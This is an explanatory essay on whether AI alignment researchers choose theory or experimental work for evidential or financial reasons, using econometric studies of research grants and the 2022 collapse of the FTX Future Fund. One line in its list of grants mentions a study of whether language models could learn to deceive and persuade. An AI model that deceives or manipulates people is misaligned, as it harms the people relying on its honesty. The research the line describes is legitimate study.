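# Funding shocks and what alignment researchers choose to work on

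## What a sudden change in funding can show about researchers' motives

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including future systems that may outperform humans at most intellectual work. The field is small: McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, a slightly wider category, compared with his estimate of about 300 three years earlier. Some work for AI companies, some for universities or government institutes, and many for non-profit groups that depend on a few large philanthropic funders. Others work alone, with or without a grant. Because there are few donors, one decision or bankruptcy can end the income of many researchers at once. This has happened several times since 2022, and what those researchers did next is relevant to an old argument about why people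 in the field choose their topics.

### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

*Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual work on what an ideal agent is, independent of any current AI system. An agent here means anything that chooses actions to achieve goals. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave the name to its 2014 research plan in 2016 to distinguish it from a parallel plan on machine-learning systems.

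Soares and Fallenstein's plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), sets out four problems in designing a reliable agent: how it should model a world that contains it, what an ideal decision procedure looks like, how it should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it should reason about an agent more intelligent than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) approaches the modelling problem through Alexei, a character playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. A factory robot, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, which is far too big for it to model completely, and people can alter its sensors.

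Soares and Fallenstein argued that some of this theory has to come before the engineering, using chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. Poe lacked the idea of an ideal player that works back through a tree of possible moves, which Claude Shannon described in 1950. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the concept it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the daily work of such research as reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. He sees no use for experiments on today's models because he thinks they do not yet display what he is trying to understand.

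*Prosaic alignment* is work on aligning AI built by scaling up today's machine-learning methods, mostly through experiments on existing models. The term dates from 2016 and at first described the supposition that AI of human-level generality might arrive without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that the looser meaning arose because anyone who accepts this supposition can try out proposals on existing systems. One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Cotra (2021) made the argument for language models in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She thought that people who learn to supervise a model that already exceeds them in one narrow skill are practising a small version of the eventual problem.

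From about 2020, prosaic work grew much larger than agent foundations. McAleese's list of technical safety groups has more than fifty founded in 2020 or later, and two of them do agent foundations. In 2025 the three active agent-foundations groups had about eight of the roughly 600 staff, and MIRI's ten-person technical effort is listed as ending in 2024. These numbers are rough because McAleese guessed at staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and he counted organisations, so people who work alone hardly appear. Counting papers would also miss people. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, found theory mostly on the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, and applied work mostly on preprint servers, so a survey of preprints would miss many theorists. Even so, correcting for these gaps probably wouldn't make agent foundations a large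 part of the field.

If the field roughly doubled in three years, theorists' share of it could have fallen just because newcomers chose other work, even if no theorist changed their mind.

### Evidence or incentives

Two accounts could explain why researchers moved to prosaic work. On the *evidence account*, the success of ever larger language models convinced them that scaled-up machine learning was the likely route to powerful AI. On the *incentive account*, companies and funders offered money, jobs and status for experiments on existing models, and researchers either followed these rewards or eventually found themselves without a position. Both can be true of the same person, but they differ on what that person would do if the money vanished and the evidence stayed.

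Aschenbrenner (2023) gives a short version of the evidence account in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He says basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition, so he expects progress in alignment to come the same way. A commenter on Altair's essay went further, asking why anyone should trust a theory of agents on the first dangerous system if it explains nothing about present models or humans. Another reader answered that relativity, information theory and Turing's machines all began with thinking rather than measurement, and the critic replied that physicists then checked their theories against experiments. Whoever is right, these reasons ought to matter as much to a researcher with no salary as to one with a large salary, which makes the account testable. Researchers do sometimes give up an agenda because of its results alone. In *MIRI 2020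 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and also that its funding was good.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, gives the fullest statement of the incentive account, and much of it involves no greed. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be doing whatever produces visible results, though none of them decided that visible results mattered most. Wentworth also describes a version for companies, in which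 a chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI hears two safety thinkers and adopts the one whose views leave room for racing.

Wentworth also thinks that newcomers shy away from any problem they see no way to start on, a claim that grant records could not confirm or refute. A later reviewer of his post replied that much of what he criticises is correct prioritising by tractability, and accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones. His dividing line also differs slightly from the one between prosaic work and agent foundations, since Alice's and Bob's problems both came from thinking about today's methods.

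### Why watching researchers is not enough

Asking researchers why they chose their agendas reveals little about their motives. Almost all of them can give a technical justification, and someone who drifted toward funded work would probably give the same one as someone persuaded by the evidence.

Comparing funded researchers with unfunded ones is not much better. If the funded ones do more prosaic work, the grants may have drawn them to it, or funders who liked such work may have picked researchers who had already chosen it. Researchers and funders may also have read the same papers about language models and changed their minds in the same year.

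Economists have long had the same problem in studying schooling and pay. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular summary of the work of David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, notes that American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of education. But people who stay in school differ in other ways from people who leave, and might have earned more even without the extra schooling. Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays to get around this problem. Children born in the same calendar year start school together but may leave on reaching 16 or 17, so those born early in the year can leave with less schooling. The time of year a child is born is a matter of chance. By comparing people born early and late in the year, Angrist and Krueger estimated the return to a year of schooling at 9%, higher than the raw figure, though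 most people would have expected it to be lower.

A *funding shock* is a sudden change in available money that the affected researchers did not cause. It can serve as a *natural experiment*, an event that changes conditions for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the question under study. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, for instance, grantees of its charitable fund lost money for reasons unrelated to the merits of their agendas, and the case for or against their topics stayed the same.

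### Difference-in-differences

However, comparing what those grantees worked on before and after FTX's collapse would mix its effects with those of other changes. New evidence kept arriving, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the collapse. Separating these effects requires a *comparison group* of similar people whom the collapse did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without it.

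Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage is the standard illustration. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. They compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with the change just over the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the labour market was much the same, and found that the higher wage had no effect on the number of jobs. Economists call the calculation *difference-in-differences*:

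effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new funder of alignment research opens, and someone classifies researchers' topics just before it opens and again four years later. Among researchers who get its grants, the share doing prosaic work rises from 40% to 70%. Among those who never have a grant, it rises from 20% to 45%. The effect of the funding is then the difference between the two increases, (70 − 40) − (45 − 20) = 5 percentage points, so most of the rise among grantees would have happened without the grants.

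That answer assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the grants the funded group would also have moved by 25 points. Nobody can observe this, and whether unfunded researchers make a fair comparison group is doubtful enough to need separate treatment. The starting levels also matter, because in proportional terms the unfunded group moved faster, multiplying its prosaic share by 2.25 compared with 1.75 for the funded group. An analyst who expected equal proportional growth would have predicted 90% for the funded researchers and concluded that the grants had held them back by 20 points.

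The 25 points that both groups share are not necessarily explained by evidence either. Unfunded researchers also want jobs and the respect of their colleagues, and some will choose a topic because they hope to win a grant with it later. The 5-point difference measures the effect of receiving the money, but not how much the prospect of money influenced everyone.

The field is also small. With 40 people in each group at each date, the 5-point result has a standard error of about 15 points. Detecting an effect of that size would require a standard error of about 2.5 points, which takes almost 1,400 people per group at each date if every count samples different people. The whole technical field in 2025 had fewer than half that many people. Following the same individuals over time helps, but realistically the alignment cases can reveal only large effects.

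Angrist and Imbens showed that any natural experiment has a further limit. It measures an event's effect only on people whose behaviour the event changed. A rule that lets pupils leave school at 16 makes no difference to a pupil who was always going to university. Similarly, a cancelled grant provides evidence about researchers whose choices depended on it, but little about a tenured professor or someone with savings.

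### People who leave

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that each group contains the same people before and after the funding shock. This is often false, because people who lose their income most commonly find another, possibly outside the field.

In another invented case, 80 of 100 independent researchers do theory and 20 do prosaic work. Money runs short, 40 of the theorists quit, and nobody who stays changes topic. The prosaic share still rises from 20% to 33%, or 20 of the remaining 60. This is the *survivor effect*, a change in a group's average that happens because some members leave, though nobody who stays has changed. The same thing happens when Wentworth's Alice leaves for policy work and Bob stays.

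Departures can change the share enough to reverse a conclusion. If 56 theorists had quit instead of 40, the prosaic share would have reached 45%, which would account for the entire rise among unfunded researchers in the earlier example without anyone switching. If the funded group lost nobody, the true difference in switching would be 30 percentage points, not the calculated 5. Departures can also hide a shift toward prosaic work. When a prosaic independent takes a job at an AI company, they drop out of the count of independents, and those who remain look more theoretical.

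Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, derived the bias that results when an analyst wrongly assumes that a group's make-up stayed the same. Allowing for changes that never took place makes the estimate less precise, so they also propose a test to help choose between the two approaches. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) deals with people who drop out of the data. Under its assumptions, the bias disappears if staying in the data is unrelated to the outcome a person would have had without the shock. Theorists who quit because nobody pays for theory don't meet that condition.

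With a group this small, the practical remedy is to follow named people and count those who leave. In the example, 20 of the 60 who stayed were doing prosaic work at the start, and 20 were at the end. A study can also put limits on what the leavers might have done. If all 40 had stayed in the field, the prosaic share would have been 20% if none of them had switched to prosaic work and 60% if all of them had.

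### What each account predicts

| Who | Evidence account | Incentive account |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their money | Keep their topic, or go on shifting at the same pace as everyone else; some quit | Move to whatever the remaining funders and employers pay for; some quit |
| People who never had money | Move toward prosaic work about as fast as funded colleagues | Move little, except those angling for a grant or a job |
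| People who leave a well-paid post | Carry on with the same agenda elsewhere | Drop the agenda, or take up the one the next employer wants |

Quitting appears under both accounts in the first row, so it is not evidence for either. It shows that money affects whether a person can do research at all, which nobody disputes. The third row looks the most promising, because pay does not easily explain why someone would give up a large salary and keep the same agenda. But people who resign are self-selected and may have cared unusually little about money to begin with. Cases where an employer closed the team are closer to a natural experiment.

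Losing funding pushes researchers toward a topic only if the remaining money favours it. Suppose a funder that supported theory and experiments equally shuts down, and the remaining sources are just as even-handed. If researchers choose topics for money, we should expect lower incomes and more departures, but no change of direction among those who stay. If the remaining money is mostly salaries at AI companies, we should expect a move to prosaic work. That move may be slow, because changing topic takes time and means losing some skill and reputation. A theorist who is still proving theorems six months after losing a grant may be convinced of the agenda or may just not have retrained yet.

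Expenses can have the opposite effect. Many experiments on models need computing time, while Altair's kind of work needs little more than books. Someone whose income has stopped might therefore turn to theory because it is what they can afford, and an observer unaware of the costs could easily mistake that for conviction.

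## Grants won, lost and cut in other sciences

Alignment research has too few people for studies to detect small effects of funding, but medicine and engineering have enough. Funders in those fields keep lists of who applied for each grant and who won, and some American universities record every person a grant pays. Economists have used these records to follow thousands of scientists before and after a change in their funding. Some of the studies look at funding offered for a particular topic, and others look at funding that stopped. Almost all the scientists work at universities, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to someone living on a one-year alignment grant.

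### The price of a small change of topic

A *targeted call* is a grant competition for a topic the funder has chosen. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs these calls alongside ordinary competitions in which scientists propose their own projects. Myers (*The Elasticity of Science*, 2020) used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic.

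He needed a measure of how far a call lay from each scientist's existing work. Biomedical papers carry standard index terms, called Medical Subject Headings, for the diseases, organisms and methods they deal with. Myers compared the terms that fit a scientist's earlier papers with the terms that fit the research objectives of a call. The more they had in common, the higher the similarity score. He then looked at who applied. Calls vary both in how close they are to a given scientist's work and in how much money they offer, so the pattern of applications reveals how much extra money makes up for extra distance. Scientists also prefer calls that few others will enter, and Myers's model allows for that. In simplified form:

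appeal of a call = a × similarity + b × log(award) − c × expected rivals

The records of who applied determine the weights a, b and c. If similarity falls by one unit, the award must grow by a factor of e^(a/b) for the call to stay equally attractive.

Myers estimated in a 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation of similarity took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. An award of roughly $330,000 a year would therefore have to rise to about $1.3 million. He called this change in direction qualitatively small. He left the figure out of the published version's abstract, writing only that even a small change takes a substantial amount of funding. In its summary of the working paper, the American Council on Science and Health gave the example of a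 scientist who switches from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing a vaccine for another, using the same animals and the same approach.

More money drew more applications, but closeness to the topic mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary published by the American Economic Association, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore attracts mostly people who already work on its topic or something close to it. Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

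Researchers' reluctance to change topic is usually put down to *switching cost*, the skill, time and reputation they lose by moving. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that teams that leave familiar areas may also produce less influential work. But Myers's $1 million covers everything that makes a scientist reluctant, including a plain preference for their own subject. A biologist who would have to buy new equipment and one who thinks the other virus is a waste of time would both turn down the call, and his estimate doesn't show which of them is typical. The same problem arises with the theorist who goes on proving theorems after losing a grant.

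### Applying for a grant and winning it

Myers's price is estimated from researchers' decisions to apply. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, tracked what both successful and rejected applicants published afterwards. They distinguished two ways a call for proposals could change a researcher's topic. The *funding effect* is the change caused by receiving a grant, since a winner has promised the funder certain research and now has the means to do it. The *application effect* is the change caused by applying, whether or not the application succeeds. Applicants read about the topic, work out ideas and find collaborators while preparing a proposal, and rejected applicants keep what they gained.

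Their data came from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. Between 2011 and 2018 it ran 21 targeted calls on subjects such as cybersecurity, systems biology and materials for energy. The foundation funded 152 of the 1,234 applications, which came from 931 people. For comparison, Mancuso and Broström identified scientists in Sweden who had not applied but had published in the same kinds of journal at about the time of the call. The cybersecurity call, for example, had 31 applicants and about 1,800 of these non-applicants. They then matched applicants to non-applicants with similar careers, publication records and past closeness to the topic, and used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed over time.

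Medical index terms didn't suit calls about software or metals, so Mancuso and Broström measured similarity from the words themselves. They used a program to sort the vocabulary in the titles and abstracts of everyone's papers into 200 themes, based on which words tend to occur together. Two texts can then count as similar even if they use different words for the same subject. The program scored each paper for closeness to the text of the call, and they averaged the scores for each scientist from five years before the call to five years after it.

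| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call's topic, in standard deviations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 | Application and funding effects together |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 | Application effect |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016, statistically indistinguishable from zero | Funding effect |

The movement toward the topic was modest and levelled off about three years after the call. Mancuso and Broström were surprised that winners moved no further than rejected applicants. They considered whether extra papers on other subjects had hidden an increase in winners' papers on the topic, but winners published no more than rejected applicants. Young male winners seem to have drifted away from the topic compared with those who lost, although the evidence for this is weaker. One possible reason is that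 some winners had proposed work that was already well under way and were soon looking for a new project. Mancuso and Broström compare a targeted grant to a prize, which rewards people for what they already work on and also influences many who never win it.

It is unclear how much of this is causal. Researchers already turning toward cybersecurity are more likely to answer a cybersecurity call, and their later papers would look more like the call even if applying changed nothing. Mancuso and Broström think this is a limited problem for targeted calls, because applicants can't just submit what they were already doing. They also found that applicants whose proposals were good enough to go to outside reviewers moved slightly more toward the topic, which they take as a sign that effort on the proposal matters. But good proposals may also come from people who had started on the topic earlier, so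 this doesn't settle the question. The parallel trends before the calls don't settle it either, because the matching used each person's closeness to the topic in those same years.

The estimate of zero effect for winners is also uncertain. With only 152 winning applications, the study could miss a funding effect about as small as the application effect. Mancuso and Broström also expect that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, sometimes in open competitions, in which case the comparison is between people with different grants.

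Mancuso and Broström have since published the study in *Research Policy* as *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), with the same main finding. They add that they do not claim to have definitively separated the effect of the grants from the selection of people who apply.

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for the United States. It compared the publications of scientists who won grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with those of matched scientists. After the award, the winners' work moved closer to the grant's topic than the matched scientists' work did. The change was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to bring in scientists from other fields, and smaller for the National Science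 Foundation's general calls.

The two results can be reconciled if the matched scientists in the energy study had never applied, because the comparison would then include the effect of applying as well as the effect of funding. If Mancuso and Broström had compared Swedish winners only with non-applicants, the grant would probably have appeared to move those winners too. The difference between ARPA-E and the general calls is more informative because it suggests that a funder who tries to recruit newcomers to a topic can get some. It is unclear whether the recruits needed the grant or only the invitation.

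### What happens after the grant ends

Myers found that NIH winners moved toward the call's topic more than rejected applicants did, unlike the Swedish winners. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the two results may differ because of the funder, the field or how similarity was measured. But the extra movement in Myers's data faded within about five years, and ACSH quotes his view that "much larger, sustained levels of investments" would probably be needed for a lasting change.

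*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) measured researchers' focus before, during and after a grant, and found the same return to earlier interests. People with grants for a set theme changed their focus more than comparable people whose grants left the topic open, but both groups tended to go back when the money ran out. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute, a group that studies how science works, examined Swiss and Norwegian grants. It concluded that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*.

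Researchers can also change how they describe their work more than they change the work itself. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting papers. Funders' priorities clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Counting topics in a funder's published list of grants would therefore tend to overestimate how much the funder had changed the research.

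A scientist who returns to an old topic after five years on a themed grant evidently never lost interest in it. This fits the idea that funding can change what people work on without changing what interests them. However, a professor still has a salary and a laboratory when the grant ends. Studies of lost funding are a better guide to what people do when the grant was their whole income.

### When the money stops

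In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied sudden drops in US government funding for narrow fields of research. The government funds research through programmes, each with its own subject, such as cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues found 61 programmes whose funding dropped by at least 40% in a single year, after two years without large changes, and later recovered. Interviews and case studies indicated that the drops typically resulted from a decision to increase another programme's budget that year. The timing therefore had little to do with how promising the field was, and start-ups and patents in the matching parts of private industry didn't change after the cuts.

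The study's records cover 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and include everyone paid from a research grant, from professors to undergraduates. The study linked these people to tax records, patents and biomedical publications. About 1,300 researchers had been getting more than half of their funding from a programme that was then cut. The comparison group was another 16,700 researchers who relied on programmes that never had a cut that large.

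The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers' federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed lower. Their total funding fell by only 14%, because some found money elsewhere. In fields where private sponsors were already active, private funding rose by about 29%, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Researchers whose latest federal award was at least two years old lost roughly twice as much federal money as those with a newer award. A researcher with a new multi-year grant could wait until the programme recovered.

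These researchers also published about 15% fewer papers and 26% fewer basic papers, while the number of applied papers barely changed. Their chances of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but their chances of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80%. Companies owned more of the patents, and over 40% of company-owned patents belonged to the company that had paid for the research. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is the contract, because a government grant usually leaves the researcher free to publish results or start a business, whereas a company usually wants the rights.

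The fall in basic papers may partly reflect a change of topic. But Babina and colleagues classified papers as basic or applied by how many clinical terms they contained, which is weak evidence of what question the researcher was trying to answer. The data also include people who have left university work, and someone who leaves and publishes nothing lowers the count of basic papers without having changed topic. Departures probably don't explain the whole fall, because it came from faculty, who leave less readily than students. The fall in total papers loses statistical significance when Babina and colleagues allow for correlated results among researchers in the same department or programme, but the fall in basic papers remains significant.

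The cuts reduced a researcher's chance of working at a university by about 30%, from a base of 50%. The base is low because most of the people in the data are students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), many of whom would have left universities even without the cuts.

Even a delay in funding can push people out. The R01, the NIH's main research grant, runs for four or five years and then comes up for renewal. A successful renewal can still arrive late, in part because Congress often passes the federal budget months into the financial year. Tham (2021), in *Science, Interrupted*, found that laboratories with a funding gap cut their spending by over 20% in an average month of the surrounding two years, and by over 90% in the worst month, mostly by reducing payments to staff. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

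In *The Effect of Funding Delays on the Research Workforce*, a preliminary draft that Tham co-authored, Cheng, Perlman and colleagues (2022) used tax records to find out where the staff went. They compared laboratories whose grants were renewed more than 30 days late with those whose grants were renewed within 30 days. In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made staff 5 percentage points less likely to work at a university for the next two years. About half of those who left went to American companies and had returned to universities after two years. The other half disappeared from US employment records, and the resulting 2.5-point drop in university employment was still there six years later.

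Most of the people who disappeared from the records were postdocs and graduate students, who may have taken jobs abroad. US-born staff accounted for the result, although Cheng and colleagues had wondered whether foreign-born staff would be most at risk because their visas can depend on having a job. Staff from laboratories with a funding gap who stayed in the US workforce earned 20% less than staff from laboratories without one.

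Laboratories with several R01s showed no such effects. This is evidence that late renewals weren't merely a sign of a laboratory in decline, since we'd then expect staff to leave regardless of how many grants the laboratory had. It also means that a second source of money can absorb a shock that would cause a laboratory with only one grant to lose staff.

### Change topic, change funder or leave

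Scientists who lose funding leave, replace the money or change topics, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these responses than for others. Departures are the best documented, because tax records show where people work. There is decent evidence that researchers replace some of the money from another kind of sponsor when one is available. The evidence that they change topics is indirect, mainly the fall in basic papers and the rise in patents. None of these studies of lost funding compares a scientist's topics before and after the loss in the way that Mancuso and Broström did for targeted calls.

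I suspect studies track jobs and patents more than topics partly because they are much easier to count. But this leaves a gap on topic choice, where alignment researchers disagree. Most likely, a change of topic often follows from a change of sponsor. A biologist who takes a company's money after losing a federal grant will probably do more of what the company needs, even if their opinion of the old topic hasn't changed.

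In 2025 US agencies went further and cancelled many grants partway through. These cancellations are a less clean test of topic choice than the cuts Babina and colleagues studied, because agencies cancelled some of the grants for their subject, such as diversity. A scientist who loses a grant that way learns that the government doesn't want the topic, while a biologist whose programme shrinks for one year learns very little about the merits of cardiovascular research. The collapse of FTX is closer to the temporary cut in this respect.

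### What to expect among alignment researchers

Many alignment researchers resemble the staff of a laboratory with one grant more than the professor who runs it. They are often early in their careers, and an independent researcher may have a single grant and no employer to cover a gap. If they respond as the postdocs studied by Cheng and colleagues did, a funding shock will first cause some to leave, including people who would have come back if the money had arrived three months later. Some will leave permanently even if the field's total funding soon recovers.

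It is harder to say how readily those who stay would change topic. Myers's figure of an extra $1 million a year is many times what an independent researcher lives on, but I don't think it shows that no plausible alignment grant could move anyone. Myers studied scientists with laboratories, equipment and a reputation in one speciality, and a newcomer with a laptop has much less to lose. On the other hand, switching from proving theorems about ideal agents to running experiments on language models is a bigger change than switching from one virus to another. I suspect money has its largest effect on the topic people start with, and a much smaller one on those who have already spent several years on an agenda. If so, the incentive account could hold even though hardly any individual ever switches.

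The source of replacement money matters too. University researchers in fields with private sponsors could turn to companies that wanted patents, but others had few alternatives. Alignment researchers whose philanthropic funder fails can turn mainly to other philanthropists or AI companies, and moving to the companies would usually mean more prosaic work.

The application effect makes the comparison with unfunded researchers harder. In the Swedish data, fewer than 1 in 100 potential applicants for a call applied, which left many non-applicants for comparison. But a large share of the people trying to work on alignment without a salary may have applied at some point to one of the same few funders. If a call for experiments on language models leads rejected applicants to run them anyway, funded and unfunded people will shift toward the same work, even if new evidence persuaded neither group.

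Timing also makes the effects of funding shocks hard to isolate. After the federal cuts, the number of papers didn't start to fall until the second or third year, and the Swedish applicants were still moving toward the call's topic until about the third. Alignment researchers often post results online within weeks, so their response may show up sooner. But if it took even two years, the effect of losing an FTX grant in November 2022 would have appeared in late 2024. By then OpenAI had closed two of its safety teams, and language models had improved enough to change some researchers' minds about what to work on, regardless of funding.

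## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, November 2022

The FTX Future Fund paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund opened in late February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. In November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees learned that they would not receive money they had been promised.

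### How the fund gave its money

In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million. Larger amounts went to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good ($34 million), and to protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). Even so, 262 awards in four months was a lot for this field. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million across all its subjects in the sixteen months to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

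The Future Fund was testing different ways of giving money away, and AI researchers mostly came to it by one of them:

| Route | All awards to June 2022 | AI awards |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168, about $31 million | 60, about $11 million |
| Open call | 69, about $27 million | 15, about $5 million |
| Chosen by the fund's staff | 25, about $73 million | 1, about $5 million |

*Regranting* means giving someone else a budget to award as grants. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the lower end. These regrantors sent their choices to the staff, who checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund hoped regrantors would know promising people its staff did not. It kept the regrantors' names private, so a researcher's chances depended partly on whom they knew. More than 20 regrants,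 of $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety.

The fund thought this speed had changed at least one career. A regrantor found a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a job at a law firm. If money has its largest effect on the topic people start with, we should expect cases like this.

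The open call was more conventional. The fund gave people three weeks to apply, received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, or about 4%. It had hoped to attract newcomers such as technology founders, but most of the applications that interested its staff came from people already working on these problems or already in effective altruism. Myers found something similar for medical research. The staff also complained that many applicants had shoehorned their projects into the fund's areas of interest. One exception was Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University who applied for money to concentrate on alignment. The fund said it might not otherwise have considered him.

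### An experiment that the fund could have run

Alongside the regrantors, the fund recruited more than 50 *grant recommenders*, who could propose grants through a short form but had no budget of their own. It assigned participants to versions of the programme partly at random.

A reader of the June report suggested using the difference between regrantors and recommenders the way economists use the random assignment of court cases to judges. Some judges are harsher than others, so similar defendants can get different sentences by luck, and comparing them shows the effect of a harsher sentence. Similarly, some alignment researchers happened to know a regrantor, who had a budget, while others knew a recommender, who did not. If knowing a regrantor brought in more money, a study could have compared what the two groups were working on three years later. However, more than half of the regrantors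 had made no grants by June, so knowing one would have mattered less than it sounds.

The same reader proposed a *regression discontinuity* study, which would compare applications that narrowly won funding with ones that narrowly missed it. The fund had data for this because reviewers scored applications out of ten. About 20% scored at least six, and the fund paid for 18% of those. Because everyone in the study would have applied, it would separate the effect of funding from the effect of applying, as Mancuso and Broström tried to do in Sweden. The fund planned to review its regranting trial systematically in the autumn, but FTX failed a few weeks after the trial was due to end.

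### Twenty million dollars or thirty-two

The amount of AI funding at stake is uncertain. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $20 million for February to June 2022, the same as the fund's own total, and estimates about $32 million for February to August. The larger figure comes from the fund's grants database and excludes grants after 1 August. If both totals cover the same kinds of work, the fund awarded about $12 million more in the six weeks or so after mid-June. That is roughly $8 million a month, up from less than $6 million a month before. A growing fund might well speed up its grantmaking like this, but some of the increase could come from classification. The estimate counts research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, which may not match what the fund filed under "Artificial Intelligence".

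Both totals also include awards that the fund never paid. The $32 million is therefore probably more than researchers received, but it may be less than they expected, because it excludes anything the fund promised between August and November. For scale, the *Overview* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

### Which alignment research the fund paid for

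The fund's public list of grants had 112 entries in the summer of 2022, each with a recipient, an amount and a short description. It left out more than half of the awards the fund had made by June, probably including most of the small ones to students.

Theory did well in the fund's grants. Levine's award was $1.5 million, for himself, his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department. A regrant of $200,000 went to ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that is good enough to define what alignment would mean for them. The list describes this grant as support for agent foundations. Another $100,000 paid for a student competition on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave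 up on.

The largest AI award on the list was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit out of language models. Ought wanted people to be able to supervise each step of a model's work and not only its final answer. This regrant was nearly half of the AI money that regrantors had given by June. The other 59 averaged about $100,000. Gabriel Recchia, at the University of Cambridge, got $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3 to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped non-experts judge them. Anca Dragan, at the University of California, Berkeley, got $800,000 for algorithms that learn what people value. Her colleague Sergey Levine got $600,000 to study whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade. There was also $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks that larger language models do worse on than smaller ones.

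In a rough sort, the entries with a recognisable technical subject total about $1.8 million for theory and $7.8 million for machine-learning work. Without Lionel Levine, the theory total drops to $0.3 million, and without Ought, the machine-learning total drops to $2.8 million. Many smaller entries don't fit either category because their descriptions just say "research on AI safety" or something similar. This poor record of small grantees' original topics makes it harder to show that any of them changed topic.

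The Future Fund paid for both theory and experiments, and its support for theory was generous given how few people in the field do theory full-time. The collapse therefore removed a funder that had not been pushing its grantees toward experiments. Whether the collapse pushed researchers toward experiments depends on who replaced the money.

### The resignations and the unpaid promises

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants". Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five who signed, published his case for experimental alignment research the following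 year.

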